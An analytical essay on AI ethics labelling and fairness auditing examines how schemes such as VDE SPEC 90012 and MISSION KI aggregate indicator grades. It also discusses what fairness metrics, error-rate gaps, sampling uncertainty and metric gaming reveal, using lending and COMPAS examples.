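An assessor may have to combine fairness metrics with other indicators. The AI Ethics Impact Group lists twelve for transparency alone, and few lenders would do equally well on all of them, so someone has to decide whether a clear explanation for applicants can make up for missing records about the data.

The AI Ethics Impact Group treats indicators as necessary conditions, so they may not be weighed against or substituted for one another. But it allows the values observed under different indicators to affect each other. One value can compensate for another, two can amplify each other, and a value beyond a negotiated limit can have a "killer" effect, meaning that it alone determines the result.

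Suppose a lender keeps poor records of where its data came from but publishes its whole model. If the values compensate for each other, publishing the model raises the rating that the poor records lowered. The values amplify each other if poor records do more harm when applicants cannot correct errors in their files. There is a killer effect if a lender fails, whatever else it does, because it lets nobody inspect its model, not even a court.

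If the published model can make up for the poor records, good records do not seem necessary. The group could mean that every assessment must include the indicator. A school can require all pupils to sit a mathematics exam and still let a good mark in English make up for a bad one in mathematics. This reading is consistent, but it makes the indicator necessary for the assessment, whereas the group says that indicators are necessary for fulfilling the criterion.

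A better interpretation is that each indicator has a required minimum. The lender might have to name every supplier of its data, and beyond that a better explanation could make up for thinner records. This fits the idea of killer effects, and it is consistent because trade-offs are allowed only above the minimum. But it is a weaker claim than the group's, because it rules out trade-offs only below the minimum, and people negotiate where the minimum is set.

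### School grades and water quality

The group's advice on labels is stricter. It proposes a label like the energy efficiency label, with a grade for each of six values, and compares two ways of calculating the grades. Schools take averages, so a pupil with a D in one mathematics test and a B in another gets a C. In water quality ratings, a bad phosphate level lowers the overall rating whatever the salt level. The group recommends the second method, which it calls minimum requirements, because it considers all indicators equally important and necessary. Yet in a note to the same passage, it says that indicators can compensate for each other, which it had earlier said only of the indicators' values.

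The note also gives the example of developers who check a system for biases but do nothing about the ones they find, and so might as well not have checked. That is a good reason not to let checking make up for a failure to correct, but it doesn't apply to every pair of indicators. The group's list for transparency includes access to the settings that control how a model learns and an authority that mediates disputes, and people could benefit from either without the other.

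Minimum requirements can differ between indicators, whereas letting the lowest grade decide holds every indicator to the same standard. For example, the people who run the label could require an A for records but only a C for access to the model before a system gets a B for transparency. The group leaves such requirements to negotiation among everyone with a stake in the label. But people who demand more of one indicator than of another will often do so because they think it matters more, so they are still weighing the indicators, just earlier in the process.

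The group admits that, under its method, a developer whose system has an overall B gains nothing by improving a single indicator. It suggests adding a plus sign to the grade of a system that exceeds enough of the requirements.

Another drawback is that the top grade may be unattainable. One of the group's indicators for justice is whether developers have analysed the training data for biases, and the best answer is that they ensure demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity. If an A for justice required that answer, the lender in the earlier example, whose two groups have different base rates, could get an A only by making decisions unrelated to who would repay.

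### Anchors and averages

VDE SPEC 90012, the 2022 specification based on the group's model, gives up the idea that every indicator is necessary. Hauschke and Hildebrandt grade each indicator from A to G and distinguish three types:

- A negative anchor is a necessary condition. If its grade is G, the whole criterion gets a G.
- A positive anchor is a sufficient condition. If its grade is A, the whole criterion gets an A.
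- Assessors average the grades of all other indicators, called score indicators, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to 6 for G. They also include any anchor that has not already settled the result.

Assessors check the negative anchors first and stop if they find a G. This order should never affect the result if the anchors are well chosen. A system that meets a truly sufficient condition also meets every necessary one, so no system could get an A on a positive anchor and a G on a negative one.

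Under the specification's positive anchor, a developer gets an A for protecting personal data if it can justify the claim that its data set contains none, whatever its answers about attacks on the system. This is sensible, since attackers cannot extract personal data that the data set does not contain. The other indicators under this criterion are therefore not necessary for meeting it.

The criterion of intelligibility, for example, averages four indicators: whether the developer chose the most intelligible model that would do the job, how far people can explain the system, whether the interface informs users, and whether the explanations inform the people affected. Suppose a lender gets an A on three of them but a G on the second, because nobody knows how to interpret its model. Its scores of 0, 6, 0 and 0 average 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. The lender would then have a better than middling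 grade for intelligibility, even though nobody could explain its decisions and rejected applicants could still be given carefully tested explanations of them.

The result would be very different if the second indicator were a negative anchor.

| Grades on the four indicators | If the second is a score indicator | If the second is a negative anchor |
|---|---|---|
| A, G, A, A | average 1.5, so C | G |
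| A, F, A, A | average 1.25, so B (or C) | average 1.25, so B (or C) |

(The uncertainty in the second row comes from the instruction to round "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest integer or the next one up. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's own example rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both.)

With an anchor, an improvement from G to F on one indicator raises the criterion from G to B. For this indicator, F means that the model is "only theoretically comprehensible", which helps applicants little. If the lender then made its model fully interpretable, the criterion would rise only from B to A. The smallest improvement therefore has by far the largest effect on the criterion's grade, and two assessors who disagreed about whether the model deserved an F or a G would give the criterion grades five steps apart.

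Jumps like this are sometimes reasonable. British driving examiners fail anyone who cannot read a number plate at 20 metres, and they give no credit for better eyesight. That limit is reasonable because it roughly separates people who can see well enough to drive from those who cannot. A negative anchor's limit, by contrast, is always between F and G. If a committee thought applicants needed a usable explanation, it would have to rewrite the grades so that anything less counted as a G.

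The specification's tables label one indicator as a positive anchor and none as a negative anchor. Under these tables, a poor result on one indicator can't override the average, so the lender whose model can't be explained receives a C.

### Values have no anchors

Assessors then average the criteria to get a grade for each value. This level has no anchors, and every criterion counts equally because, according to Hauschke and Hildebrandt, all criteria have the same significance.

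Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A lender gets a G for the first criterion if it has no definition of fairness, uses no fairness metrics, has never looked for bias in its data, and does equally badly on the other questions about development. If it also monitors its suppliers, runs its servers on renewable energy, and gets an A for the other two criteria, its average is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is a C for fairness. A bank that saw only this grade when buying the lender's system could not tell it from one with a C on all three criteria.

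The same thing can happen with privacy. The first of its three criteria is a single question, whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, and the only possible grades are A for yes and G for no. An organisation that breaks the law but does perfectly on the other two criteria gets a C for privacy. Compliance with the law is about the most obvious candidate for a necessary condition in the document, yet a well-designed consent process can help to make up for its absence.

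Giving criteria equal weight also gives indicators very unequal weights. Fairness during development has seven indicators, so whether a developer uses fairness metrics accounts for 1/21 of the fairness grade, ignoring rounding. The criterion on working conditions has two indicators, and a developer that uses no outside workers to label its data may skip one of them. The remaining indicator, on monitoring the supply chain, then accounts for a third of the grade, seven times as much. This ratio looks more like an accident of how many questions the committee wrote under each heading than a judgment about the importance of supply chains.

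Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse the committee of adjusting them to suit a particular company. But choosing them is still a judgement about importance, and the committee makes another whenever it splits one criterion into two.

In one place, the specification allows no compensation. If a system uses several data sets, the one with the worst documentation determines the grade, so a developer can't hide one bad data set among many harmless ones. Suppose this rule gives a lender a G for documenting the origin of its data. Under the same criterion, the lender gets an A for analysing what the data sets contain, so the average is 3 and the criterion gets a D. If the other three criteria for transparency all get an A, the average of the four is 0.75, and the lender's grade for transparency is B. Although the lender's other data sets could not offset the bad one, its good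 grades for the other indicator and criteria offset nearly all of the penalty.

### How much compensation to allow

Economists and statisticians who build indices face the same choice. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines a country's results for health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three results until 2010, and since then it has been their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

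A country with results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. Its geometric mean is only 0.62, while the balanced country still has 0.70. Under the arithmetic mean, raising the 0.3 to 0.4 adds as much to the index as raising one 0.9 to 1. Under the geometric mean, the first improvement adds 0.063 and the second adds 0.022.

The geometric mean therefore allows compensation but makes it more expensive as the weakest result falls, and if one result is zero, the index is zero whatever the others are. Both means belong to one family. For positive results x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

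M = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^r]^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as r goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest result. Atkinson's measure of inequality uses the same formula to find the income y*, with r = 1 − e. Choosing r, like choosing e, is a value judgement, because r determines how much strong results can make up for weak ones.

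Another problem with using the geometric mean is that the specification scores an A as 0, so a single A would make the mean zero and give any system a perfect result. The scores have to be reversed, so that G is the lowest. The table compares several rules, with results rounded to the nearest grade.

| Rule | A, G, A, A | A, F, A, A | C, C, C, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | C | B | C |
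| Arithmetic mean, with the second indicator as a negative anchor | G | B | C |
| Geometric mean, from G = 0 to A = 6 | G | C | C |
| Geometric mean, from G = 1 to A = 7 | D | C | C |
| Lowest grade | G | F | C |

The two geometric rows use the same grades and differ only in whether G counts as 0 or 1, which is enough to move the first system from G to D. The makers of the Human Development Index had to fix a zero too, and they count a life expectancy of 20 years as 0. They can at least argue about whether 20 is a sensible number of years. It is much less clear what would show that a model nobody can interpret has an intelligibility of 0 and not 1. (The arithmetic mean escapes this problem but not a related one, since it assumes that the step from A to B is as large as the step from F to G.)

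People can also avoid averages by ranking the indicators. Under a lexical order, they compare systems on the most important indicator and look at the next only to break a tie. Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over economic gains in this way. The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends ranking when whole values, such as privacy and reliability, conflict. Regulators would set the order for each application, or users would follow their own preferences. The group also suggests giving priority to the values that most affect what people will be able to do later.

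A lexical order rules out compensation, but it lets a trivial difference on the first indicator outweigh everything else. Suppose fairness comes first and a regulator measures it by the gap in true positive rates. A lender with a gap of 0.010 then ranks above one with a gap of 0.011, even if only the second explains its decisions. The regulator could treat all gaps below 0.05 as equal, but it would then need a reason for choosing 0.05.

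The best rule for combining grades depends on how the indicators are related. If one is worthless without the other, as with finding biases and correcting them, the lower grade should count. If they are different ways of achieving the same thing, the higher grade should count, and the VDE specification has a similar rule for what it calls alternative indicators. An average makes sense if each indicator contributes something by itself and people would accept less of one in exchange for more of another. None of these relations holds among all the indicators of transparency, let alone those of fairness, so any single rule will be wrong for some of them. A committee could choose a rule for each group of indicators and publish the individual grades beside the total, so that a buyer can see whether a product with a C overall got a G on any indicator.

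### The specification's successors

In November 2024, the engineering organisation IEEE merged VDE's specification with two other schemes to form the Joint Specification V1.0. IEEE worked with VDE, Positive AI and the French research institute IRT SystemX. IEEE (2024) contrasts the specification's grades on six principles with "traditional pass/fail assessments" and says that the specification addresses dependencies between the principles. The announcement does not include a rule for combining the grades.

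A year later, MISSION KI, a project funded by the German government, brought back passing and failing in a voluntary standard for AI systems below the European Union's threshold for high risk. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), published by VDE, reports that VDE helped to develop the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two testing organisations. IEEE says that the project used the Joint Specification, and VDE's specification was one of the main sources for the project's catalogue of tests.

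Under the MISSION KI standard, a company first works out how much protection its use of AI needs on each criterion. It then grades its system from A to D, where D means a requirement is not met. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the combined grade for each criterion must reach the level that its protection need implies. A high need requires an A. For example, an online shop whose recommendations rely on customers' medical purchases might have a high need to protect personal data, and even an A for transparency would not make up for a B on that criterion.

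This is a necessary condition in the ordinary sense, but it is more flexible than VDE's negative anchors because the limit can vary with the use. For example, non-discrimination matters little for a system that distributes electricity, so a company need not meet the same standard there as in recruitment. An older description in the same entry applies the test to whole values instead of individual criteria. The value that covers data includes personal data, trade secrets, data quality and access, so a company with weak protection of personal data might have passed by doing well on the rest, which testing each criterion separately prevents.

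High grades may still offset low ones within a criterion, depending on how assessors combine the indicators. The OECD's entry mentions an "aggregated rating" without giving the formula. If assessors averaged the grades as in VDE's specification, counting A as 0 and D as 3, six As and a D would average 0.43. That rounds to an A, so a system could fail one of a criterion's requirements outright and still pass the criterion, even where the protection need is high. If the lowest grade determined the result, the same system would fail.

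IEEE is also turning the Joint Specification into a full standard, P8000.1. IEEE's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as an active project, and IEEE says the working group approved the first version of the draft on April 22, 2026. The standard will give a system seven separate scores, one for each principle, with accountability added to the earlier six. Under the published scope, which contains no formula, the scores will account for "interdependencies" between principles, and assessors can select criteria to suit regional laws and values.

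When the seven scores are kept separate, a good privacy score cannot offset a poor fairness score until a rating service combines them. How the standard handles interdependencies may matter just as much. In VDE's specification, a developer that keeps no record of its data's origin loses marks under both transparency and accountability. A rule about interdependencies could remove this double counting, on the grounds that the developer has made only one mistake. It could also keep both penalties or even increase them, because without records, applicants cannot understand a decision and courts cannot establish who was responsible for it.

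## What does a metric's value show about whether a system is fair?

If a metric tests a necessary condition for fairness, failing the test shows that a system is unfair, but passing doesn't show that it is fair. Suppose a regulator and a lender agree that fair lending requires equal true positive rates across groups. If the actual rates are 0.80 in one group and 0.60 in the other, the lending is unfair by that standard, whatever else the lender does well. If the rates are 0.80 in both groups, the lending isn't unfair in this way but could still be unfair in others.

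Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, warn that organisations can pick a convenient test to give a false impression of ethical conduct, which they call "fairwashing". They also describe how a system can pass a test chosen in good faith and still treat many people badly, because equality between groups can hide gaps within them. Suppose a lender approves the following applicants, who are all equally likely to repay.

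| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Men | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

A lending system can show no gap between women and men, or between older and younger applicants, even though an older woman is a quarter as likely to get a loan as an older man. Further tests would help, since each can rule out some kind of unfairness. But passing them would prove the system fair only if the conditions tested were together sufficient for fairness, and nobody has produced a list of conditions that are.

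If Hedden is right that most fairness metrics are not necessary conditions for fairness, failing one of them does not prove that a system is unfair. The failure may still be evidence of unfairness, which an auditor has to weigh.

### Gaps as signs of unfairness

Hellman starts from the difference between what people should believe and what they should do. In one example, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies but treats the baby anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The doctor's belief depends on the evidence, but the decision to treat also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts similarly demand more certainty than civil courts, on the old principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

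This makes it natural to compare the ratio of the two kinds of mistake across groups. A system that mostly errs against one group and mostly in favour of another seems to apply the ten-to-one principle more generously to the second. With the COMPAS error rates given earlier, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is about 1.7 (49/29) for black defendants and about 0.5 (26/49) for white defendants. Hellman thinks such a difference suggests that something is wrong. The tool may rely on biased data, or it may compound an earlier injustice.

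Hellman describes the ratio both as the number of false positives to the number of false negatives and as the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and the two can give different results. The lender from the earlier sections made 10 mistakes of each kind in group A and 4 of each kind in group B, so the first ratio is 1 in both groups and gives no cause for suspicion. The ratio of the rates is 1 in A (0.20/0.20) but 0.25 in B (0.05/0.20).

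The direction of the errors also matters. In another of Hellman's examples, a professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors lower their grades, raise them, or do both equally.

Hertweck and colleagues hold that fairness metrics compare groups' shortfalls from what justice requires. They treat a gap between those shortfalls as a sign of structural injustice. They imagine a teacher marking students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority and a B to everyone else. If 95 students get a B and 5 get a C, the grades as a whole look nearly perfect, and only comparing the two groups' averages reveals the bias.

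A metric can also show no disparity between groups when a system is unfair. A bank clerk who tosses a coin for each applicant will approve about half of every group if there are enough applicants. Comparing the groups gives no sign of structural injustice, yet about half of the people who would repay are denied a loan for no reason. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that an assessor needs one test for how far individuals are from getting what they should, and another for how those shortfalls are distributed across groups. They urge practitioners not to take a good result on the second test as proof of fairness.

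### How far should a gap change an auditor's mind?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a suspicion. It is how often people would see the evidence if the suspicion were true, divided by how often they would see it if the suspicion were false. An auditor multiplies her prior odds by this ratio to get the odds she should give the suspicion after seeing the evidence.

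The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose one lender in five discriminates against some group, and an auditor looks for gaps of more than 10 percentage points in true positive rates.

| What the auditor finds | Among lenders that discriminate | Among lenders that do not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that this lender discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | 60% | 15% | 4 | rises from 20% to 50% |
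| No gap | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | falls from 20% to 11% |

Before the auditor finds a gap in rates, the odds that the lender discriminates are 1 to 4. The gap raises them to 4 to 4, so the auditor should think discrimination as likely as not. That justifies opening the lender's files but not fining it. If lenders that don't discriminate always had equal rates, their chance of showing a gap would be zero instead of 15 per cent, and a gap would prove discrimination.

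Sometimes a gap in false positive rates should not change the auditor's view of whether a lender discriminates. The base rates in groups A and B are 0.50 and 0.20, so by Chouldechova's identity, a lender whose approvals are equally reliable in both groups will almost inevitably have unequal false positive rates. If 95 per cent of discriminating lenders and 95 per cent of the others would show such a gap, the likelihood ratio is 1. Equal false positive rates would then be more surprising, and the auditor might ask how the lender achieved them.

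She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a lender's false positive rates and selection rates both differ between groups, she can't multiply the two likelihood ratios as if the gaps were independent evidence, because both rates include the same wrongly approved applicants.

An auditor will rarely be able to do this calculation with real figures, because nobody has a list of lenders labelled "fair" and "unfair" from which to get such percentages. The calculation is still useful because it makes her ask how often a lender that did nothing wrong would show the same gap, which people who report a disparity often fail to ask.

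### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that decision makers who hold everyone to the same standard will usually have unequal error rates across groups. An auditor checking whether a lender applies the same standard to two groups would look at people on the margin, those the lender only just approves or refuses. Error rates also depend on people who are not close to the margin. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

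Suppose a second lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 |

It might approve everyone with a chance of at least 0.6, or it might discriminate by requiring 0.7 in group B.

| | Group A, threshold 0.6 | Group B, same threshold | Group B, threshold 0.7 |
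|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 42/50 = 0.84 | 26/40 = 0.65 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| True positive rate | 42/52 = 0.81 | 26/38 = 0.68 | 14/38 = 0.37 |
| False positive rate | 8/48 = 0.17 | 14/62 = 0.23 | 6/62 = 0.10 |

With a single threshold, all three rates differ between the groups. When the lender discriminates, it refuses 20 people in B who are as likely to repay as 10 people it approves in A, but the gap in predictive values shrinks from 19 points to 14. An auditor who relied on that metric would judge the lender to be fairer when it discriminates. The true positive rates are a better guide here, since the gap between them grows from 12 points to 44, but the auditor would have to know that an even-handed lender would have a 12-point gap.

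Investigators have long tested for bias by comparing predictive values. If borrowers from a minority repay more often than white borrowers, they infer that the lender is approving only exceptionally good applicants from the minority. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why this inference can be wrong. If borrowers in group B repay less often than those in group A even when B faces the higher approval threshold, the test would wrongly suggest that the lender favours B. Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the older test can mislead in practice.

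False positive rates can differ between groups even when the groups have equal base rates, or when risk is predicted about equally well for both. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that a single threshold can produce unequal detention and false positive rates in two populations with the same average risk, much as in Hedden's coin rooms. Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted rearrest for violent offences in the COMPAS data from Broward County, where 21 per cent of black and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for such offences. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, which was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. The false positive rate was still much higher for black defendants, so the gap did not come from worse predictions about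 them.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* points out that an algorithm's threshold can usually be read directly, so an auditor with access to the system would learn more by checking it than by inferring it from error rates. But a single threshold does not prove that a system is fair, because the same score may correspond to different risks for different people. In Broward County, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be stricter with women. Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. The bank could refuse nearly all black applicants while applying one threshold to calibrated scores.

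How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the auditor suspects. If she suspects that the lender sets a higher bar for group B, a gap that arises from unequal base rates is almost no evidence of that. But if she has Hellman's second suspicion, that the lender compounds an earlier injustice, unequal base rates are part of what she is looking for. A gap in error rates can lead her to the southern town and its landlords even though the lender treats every application alike. That would give her reason to ask what lenders owe to people whom others have wronged, but not to accuse this lender of bias.

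### What 100 applicants can show

Rates also vary by chance. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) recommend that institutions report a confidence interval with every fairness metric and say how they calculated it. The three work for the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, which published the discussion paper in July 2026, but they stress that it is not an official position.

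For a rate p measured on n people, a rough 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The first lender approved 20 of 100 applicants in group B, so its selection rate there is 0.20 ± 0.08, or between 0.12 and 0.28. In group A it is 0.50 ± 0.10. The interval for a gap uses the sum of the two groups' values of p(1 − p)/n under the square root.

| Metric | Gap between A and B | Rough 95% interval for the gap |
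|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| True positive rate | 0 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | −0.21 to 0.21 |

The lender looked perfect on the last two metrics, but the data are compatible with a gap of 20 points in either direction. Although there are 100 applicants in B, only 20 of them would repay, and the true positive rate depends on those 20 alone. (The formula is crude for such small numbers. Chhun and colleagues mention exact tests and resampling as alternatives.)

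They therefore warn that a statistically insignificant gap does not prove fairness, and ask institutions to state the smallest gap their data could have revealed. Here, the true positive rates would have to differ by about 35 percentage points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, she would need about 490 people in each group who would repay, which at B's base rate means almost 2,500 applicants.

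Even though the auditor has the lender's complete records, these 200 people are a sample if she wants to know how the lender's way of deciding treats people like them. Next year's applicants would give somewhat different rates. Her figures are free of sampling error only if she wants to know how many of these 200 people got loans.

Fixed limits on a single measured value don't account for this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes comparing such a value with an often arbitrary threshold as the earliest and most rudimentary way to detect unfairness, and proposes statistical tests that also work for small samples. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule crude because it will often flag practices that need no scrutiny and miss others that do. For example, if the clerk with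 the coin handles 100 applicants from each group, one group's approval rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's more than one time in ten. With 1,000 from each, this will almost never happen.

Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. If a system is perfectly fair and an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. She can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, for example by lowering the level to 0.25 per cent, but then she will miss more of the real gaps. Regoli and colleagues point out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, while the people in each become too few for reliable conclusions. An auditor who wants to detect whether a lender mistreats older women therefore needs far more data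 than one who only compares women with men.

Training involves random choices, so training the same model twice on the same data can give two different gaps. Developers can reduce this source of doubt by repeating the training and reporting how much the gap varies, which Chhun and colleagues advise for the most critical systems.

### When the metric becomes a target

So far the lender has not been aiming for a particular value. Suppose the regulator announces that it will check false positive rates, which are 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B. The lender advertises to people in group A who have no chance of getting a loan, 150 of them apply, and it correctly refuses them all. Its false positive rate in A is now 10/200, or 0.05, the same as in B. The base rate and the selection rate in A both fall to 50/250, or 0.20, matching those in B. The true positive rates and predictive values were already equal.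 The lender now passes every test in the first table of loan decisions, though it has not changed its decision about any of the original applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a less contrived example. Suppose prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against black people, and courts release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk. The extra arrests improve the metric. They lower the false positive rate for black defendants by adding people who will not reoffend, while the number of such people in detention stays the same.

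Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, observe that developers who train a model to satisfy a fairness metric must assume that their case is an exception to the law. They argue that fairness metrics are particularly sensitive to it, because these simple formulas stand in for complicated ideas about equality and discrimination.

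Most fairness metrics require equality between groups, and a system can meet that requirement by making the better group's number worse. A lender can close a gap by lending badly, whereas a school can't raise its average grade by teaching badly. This is a better reason for particular caution about fairness metrics than the complexity of fairness, since exam grades and hospital waiting times also stand in for complicated things.

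To work out when a metric is justified, Weerts and colleagues extend the framework that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi used for statistical parity. That framework runs from people's innate potential to the decision, to which they add a last stage, the good or harm the decision does to the person. They then ask at which stage the inequality arises, and what happens if developers try to correct it by giving each group its own threshold.

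| Where the inequality arises | Metric that may be justified | What separate thresholds do |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances shaped people's characteristics | Statistical parity if a positive decision is good for everyone; otherwise perhaps equalized odds | Can help, if someone knows how large the effect of the injustice was |
| The data misrepresent people's characteristics | Statistical parity, if the groups are really alike | Help if the error lowers everybody's score by about the same amount |
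| The model predicts less well for one group | Equalized odds | Cannot improve the predictions |
| The same decision does more harm or good in one group | Depends on how much harm or good | No general answer |

The second row is close to an exception to Goodhart's law. If biased managers marked down every woman's appraisal by roughly the same amount, lowering the threshold for women by that amount would correct for the bias. But if a disease is harder to detect in one group because more of its members have no symptoms, doctors could equalize treatment rates only by treating more people in that group without knowing which of them are ill. Statistical parity may be the right measure in both cases, but aiming for it works only in the first.

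### Equal by making things worse

Optimisation does most harm in the third row. Suppose the first lender makes the same decisions in group A as before, but has so little data on group B that it approves only 8 of the 20 people who would repay, along with 8 of the 80 who would default. It can't improve its predictions in B by moving a threshold, but it can toss a coin for everyone it was going to approve in A and refuse those who get tails. On average, this gives the following results.

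| | A, before the coin | A, after the coin | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 40/50 = 0.80 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Approved, among those who would default | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/50 = 0.10 | 8/80 = 0.10 |

Equalized odds now holds exactly, but twenty people in A who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in B gains anything. Philosophers call this levelling down. Weerts and colleagues show that a well-known method for achieving equalized odds, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, can also level down by choosing at random between two thresholds. Because the choice is random, two identical applicants can get different decisions, and the lender can give neither of them a reason.

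Levelling down is easier to defend when the number of places is fixed. If an employer can interview only ten people, turning away a candidate from one group makes room for a candidate from another, who may have a claim to the place because of past injustice. A lender with enough money for everyone can't use this defence, and neither can a hospital that misdiagnoses more patients in one group to match its error rate in another.

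Equalising false positive rates can also harm the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the false positive rate for black defendants in Broward County by discarding information about them. They merged high-risk and low-risk defendants and gave them all the average score, so that fewer people exceeded the detention threshold of 25 per cent. By the time the false positive rates of the two racial groups were equal, the accuracy measure for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The black defendants who would then have stayed in jail were, in the paper's word, "unlucky" rather than the most dangerous.

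Separate thresholds avoid this waste of information but create other problems. The best way to equalise the false positive rates was to detain white defendants above a risk of 17 per cent and black defendants above 31 per cent. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but it then describes the threshold for white defendants as too strict, so theirs must be the lower one.) Corbett-Davies and Goel think this would hurt both groups, because some white defendants would be jailed needlessly and black neighbourhoods would suffer most of the crimes committed by the extra people released. That conclusion would hold with a figure other than 25 per cent, provided that the same threshold is right for both groups and that arrests are a good record of crime, which many critics of COMPAS deny.

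One remedy is to require a minimum for every group instead of equality between groups. This is how Hertweck and colleagues interpret "levelling up", which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell propose. If every group needed a true positive rate of at least 0.60, the lender with the coin would now fail in both groups instead of passing. To pass, it would have to approve more of the people in B who would repay. It could do that by approving applicants carelessly, so the regulator would need to limit defaults too. The regulator would also have to accept that one group might have a rate of 0.95 and another 0.60.

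### Value capture, and targets that still work

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different danger, value capture, which can happen without anyone cheating. People with rich and subtle values join an institution that offers them a simplified version, usually a number, and start to reason with that instead. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. A credit team that set out to avoid wronging applicants might, after a few years of quarterly reports, simply want the ratio to stay above 0.8. Unlike Goodhart's law, which is about changes in the measure, value capture is about changes in the people using it. The ratio might remain quite informative while the team stops asking what it leaves out, such as the older women in the first table.

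Adopting a crude fairness target is a loss only for those who already had richer values. A bank that never considered fairness may treat applicants better with such a target than with none.

A similar reply applies to Goodhart's law, because a target does some good whenever cheating costs more than improving. Recruiting 150 hopeless applicants costs money, and an auditor who compared this year's applications with last year's would notice them. The lender loses 20 good customers by using the coin. If better records on group B cost less than losing those customers, a lender that cares only about profit will buy the records.

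The invented figures from earlier show how much of a pass's value as evidence an audit can restore. Suppose all lenders now adjust their systems until they show no gap. Discriminating lenders then pass as often as the others, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass leaves the auditor's suspicion at 20 per cent. Now suppose she also inspects thresholds and applications, which clears every lender that doesn't discriminate and exposes three-quarters of the discriminating lenders that would have shown a gap had they not adjusted their systems. Only 55 per cent of discriminating lenders now pass, and a pass lowers her suspicion to 12 per cent, almost as far as it did before lenders began targeting the metric.

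Audits work less well against manipulation that is easy and leaves no evidence. Regoli and colleagues note that a lender may show no disparity between applicants under 30 and those over 60, even though applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. A lender that tries several age bands and reports the most flattering result has not falsified any figures, so an auditor will find nothing wrong unless the lender had to name the bands before seeing the results.

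## How can an indicator of a contested value be validated?

Auditors can catch a lender that manipulates a metric, but even an honestly reported metric may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety, as do political scientists when they measure democracy, because nobody can observe either directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Their methods for assessing it also work for fairness, to some extent.

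### Faulty scores and disputed definitions

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people associate with a word such as "democracy". The systematised concept is the version that particular researchers adopt, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are procedures for scoring cases, and the last level is the scores themselves. In the VCIO model, values resemble background concepts, criteria resemble systematised concepts, and observables resemble scores.

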